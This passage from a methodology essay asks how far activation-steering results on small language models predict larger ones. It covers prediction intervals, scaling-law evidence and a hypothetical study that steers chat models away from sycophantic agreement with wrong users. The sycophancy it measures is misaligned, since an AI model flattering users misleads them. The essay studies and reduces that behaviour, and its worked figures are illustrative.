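3. The researcher publishes the prediction, the rule for choosing settings and the test questions before anybody steers the larger model.
4. The researcher applies the rule to the larger model, runs the final test once and reports the result.

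The larger model may get its own layer and dose in step 4, because the rule allows this, but the rule itself has to stay the same. If the researcher adds deeper layers to the search after a disappointing result, the larger model is no longer a held-out test.

Fitting a curve to all the models at once is a much weaker test than predicting the largest model's result from the smaller ones. Ali and colleagues' curve for Llama 2 could have fitted almost any result from the 70B model. If they had fitted a simpler curve to the 7B and 13B models and published its prediction for the 70B model before testing that model, the result could have contradicted the prediction.

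For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the 95% interval for a new model at position $x_*$ is

$$\hat y_* \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_*-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of a model's size, $\bar x$ is its average over the tested models, and $s$ measures how far those models scatter around the line. The first two terms under the root also appear in the interval for a new model of similar size. The third widens the interval for extrapolation, and it grows with the square of the distance from the tested sizes.

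A prediction interval can be so wide that every plausible result would count as a success. The researcher should therefore calculate the interval before testing the larger model, and add more small models if the interval includes zero.

### How well small runs have predicted large ones

The best evidence on such predictions concerns training data and general ability. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to identify the best training text for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1B model, based on average performance across ten question-answering tests.

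Models with 150 million parameters picked the right collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training them took roughly 2% of the computing that the 1B models needed, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. The small models were clearly useful, but they still got about 60 pairs wrong.

A ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, where one collection overtakes another as the models grow. Curves fitted across several sizes could in principle predict one, but Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of computing. They often saw the trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

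How well the small models predicted the 1B models' results depended heavily on the test and the score. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were barely predictable. On two programming tests, the small models almost never produced a correct program, so their accuracy was of little use for predicting the 1B models' results. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a small model gave to the correct program, the share of right decisions rose from near chance to about 80%. Predictions for two mathematics tests did not improve in this way. A steering study can likewise record probabilities or logit differences in the small models, even if its final claim concerns written answers.

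Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no models at all. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard tests and found that three combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the differences. They then used the combinations to predict a model's error rate $E$ on a harder task:

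$$\log\frac{E}{1-E}\approx\beta^{\top}S+\alpha$$

$S$ is the model's position on the three combinations, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The formula was usually fitted to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested on 30 stronger ones. It predicted performance on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, and how much writing out their reasoning would help larger models on mathematics problems.

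"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" gave its fitted formulas in May 2024 as predictions for future models. It reports that the predictions remained accurate in September on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. A steering study needs a similar test, though with far fewer models.

A steering researcher could copy the method by plotting steerability against an ability score instead of a parameter count, which would put all model families on one scale. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into ability. But sycophancy and refusal also depend on chat training, so two equally able models could respond to steering very differently. The study covers abilities and prompting techniques but not safety behaviours.

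*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another, where the questions had more answer options.

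The two sets of results are compatible, since Ruan and colleagues tested far fewer tasks and described each model by several scores. But a researcher can't assume that sycophancy is among the predictable tasks, and has to use the held-out test to check whether each behaviour is predictable under each way of measuring it.

### What sampling cannot supply

Testing more models with up to 27 billion parameters will let us estimate a trend more precisely within that range, but we will still be assuming that it continues in larger models.

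*Small-Scale Experiments* shows how a prediction about larger models can depend on an assumption about the curves used to make it. It compares transformers that apply a rescaling step before each layer's computation (pre-norm) with transformers that apply it after (post-norm). The experimenters fitted curves of prediction loss to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them on models of 134 million. Each curve falls towards a floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. Post-norm appeared to win at sizes far beyond those tested when each design was given its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one. Both versions predicted the loss at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the data couldn't show which assumption was right.

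A successful held-out test supports a claim only up to the size of the model tested. If a trend from models of up to 27B parameters correctly predicts the result for an 81B model, the claim extends to 81B. Applying it to a model ten times larger still requires assuming that nothing relevant changes in between. That assumption can be reasonable, especially if the larger model has the same architecture and chat training, but it is harder to defend if the developer added a new stage of reinforcement learning. The researcher should state the assumption next to the claim so that readers can judge whether it holds for the model they care about.

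### A worked study of sycophancy steering

The following hypothetical study tests whether CAA can make chat models less sycophantic about facts, and whether it will still do so in a larger model.

The population is open-weight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The study uses four models from each of families A and B, at 1B, 3B, 9B and 27B, and one 9B model from each of families C, D and E. None of these models is distilled. The held-out model is the 81B member of family A. Real families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 cover a similar range of sizes below 81B.

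The researcher starts with 3,000 factual questions, asks them without including a user's opinion, and keeps 1,300 that all eleven smaller models answer correctly. This limits the study to fairly easy questions. The 1,300 questions are split into five separate sets: 200 for building the vector, 200 for choosing the settings, 300 for the multiple-choice test, 400 for written answers to users who are wrong, and 200 for written answers to users who are right. The questions for written answers come from subjects that the other sets do not cover.

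| Step | Calculation | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the questions | 3,000 questions | 3,000 |
| Build the vector | 200 pairs | 400 |
| Choose the user's wording | 200 questions × 3 wordings | 600 |
| Try the settings | 200 questions × 8 depths × 3 doses | 4,800 |
| Measure general ability | 500 questions × 24 settings and no steering | 12,500 |
| Multiple-choice test | 300 questions × real vector, 99 controls and no steering | 30,300 |
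| Measure ability again | 1,000 new questions, with and without steering | 2,000 |
| Written answers | 600 questions, with and without steering | 1,200 |

Each model needs 53,600 short runs and 1,200 written answers, so the twelve models need about 643,000 short runs and 14,400 written answers in total. More than half of the short runs are for the control vectors, which are made from shuffled labels and need no new recordings.

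The rule selects the setting that most reduces the probability of the sycophantic option, among those that cost at most three percentage points of general ability. If none qualifies, the model counts as unsteered, with an effect of zero. A model shows the effect if it meets four conditions:

- The real vector beats at least 95 of the 99 controls on the multiple-choice test.
- Sycophantic written answers become less frequent, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.
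- Agreement with users who are right falls by no more than five points.
- The loss of ability stays within three points on the new questions.

A family shows the effect if every tested size does.

Suppose all eleven smaller models meet the conditions. In families A and B, the share of sycophantic written answers falls by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Family | 1B | 3B | 9B | 27B |
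|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 23 | 27 | 18 |
| B | 26 | 31 | 19 | 22 |

If $x$ counts how many times the size has tripled from 1B, the best line is $\hat y = 30.1 - 3.4x$, and the models scatter around it with $s$ = 4.2. That is a realistic amount. The average gains in Raj's four models, on a multiple-choice score, were 8, 9, 16 and 17 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The 81B model is at $x$ = 4, so the prediction is

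$$16.5 \pm 2.45\times 4.17\times\sqrt{1+0.125+0.625}=16.5\pm 13.5$$

or a fall of 3 to 30 points. The interval excludes zero, so the test is worth running. For a 729B model, the same formula gives 9.7 ± 18.1, which includes no effect at all even if the line continues. The calculation also treats the eight models as independent. If members of a family deviate from the line together, the intervals are too narrow.

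The researcher publishes the prediction and then tests the 81B model. The next table gives the sentence that each outcome would justify.

| Outcome | Justified sentence |
|---|---|
| Only one model meets the conditions | "CAA can reduce sycophancy in this model." |
| The multiple-choice answers change, but the written ones do not | "The vector changes the choice between fixed options. The study found no change in written answers." |
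| A and B meet the conditions at every size, but D does not | "CAA reduces sycophancy in families A and B from 1B to 27B, and the method failed in family D." |
| All eleven smaller models meet the conditions | "CAA reduces sycophancy in all five families tested, and probably in most comparable ones." |
| The 81B model also meets them, with a fall of 3 to 30 points | "The trend up to 27B correctly predicted a reduction in family A at 81B." |
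| The 81B model meets them, with a fall outside that range | "CAA also works in family A at 81B, but the smaller models did not predict how well." |
| The 81B model does not meet them | "The effect found up to 27B did not carry over to family A at 81B under this procedure." |

In the third outcome, success in four families out of five would be consistent with the effect appearing in anywhere between 28% and 99% of families. A failure at 81B would not prove that the larger model resists steering. The written answers might show a fall of four points with an interval that includes zero, which would be consistent with the prediction but would not show whether the vector had any effect. The natural next step would be to test a larger set of questions.

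None of these sentences mentions commercial models. Extending a claim from the 81B model to a commercial model would mean generalizing across differences in developer and training as well as size.

### A version for one graphics card

A 9B model takes about 18 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A 27B model fits if the researcher stores each parameter in four bits, which takes about 14 gigabytes. To find out whether the lower precision changes the results, the researcher can run one of the 9B models at both precisions.

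Most of the reduction in runs comes from using 19 control vectors instead of 99 and measuring ability only at the best setting, which together lower the number of short runs per model from 53,600 to about 18,000. The real vector then has to beat all 19 controls to reach a p-value of 0.05, so it misses that threshold if even one control beats it by chance.

A researcher with one card can sensibly pursue only one of the two broader claims. To make a claim across families, they test one 9B model from each of five families, which provides no evidence about size. To make a claim about size, they test families A and B at 1B, 3B and 9B and predict the result for the 27B member of one of them. With the same scatter as before, this prediction has a margin of about 17 points on either side, so its interval excludes zero only if the predicted effect is larger than that. Neither design supports claims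 about models above 27B, but the researcher can still publish a prediction for the 81B model, with the code and questions, for a laboratory with more hardware to test.

Careful selection can also reduce the number of models a study needs. Ruan and colleagues calculated which set of models would give the smallest expected prediction error across their whole collection, and twelve models chosen this way predicted nearly as well as all 47. They also list sets of eight and twelve models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Those are base models from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful than the lists for a study of chat behaviour.

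### The cost to exploratory work

A critic could object that these standards would stop useful research. Many ideas in steering began with one researcher, one small model and a few prompts. If every such experiment needed twelve models and a published prediction, most would never happen, and a few wealthy laboratories would run the rest.

The objection fails because the requirements depend on the claim, so not every experiment needs the whole design. The first claim in the table, for example, needs only one model. An exploratory paper can try any number of layers and prompts, as long as it reports doing so and names the model in its conclusion. The DataDecide results support this approach, since small-model results that identify the better option four times out of five are useful for deciding what to test next, but are a poor basis for a final conclusion.

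A title about "language models" attracts more readers than one about Qwen 3.5 2B, and researchers who can't afford a larger model will have to leave the broadest claims to others. But overclaiming harms the people who build on the result. The original study of DoLa relied mainly on Llama 1 models, and Da Silva and colleagues later found little or no benefit in most of the other model families they tried.
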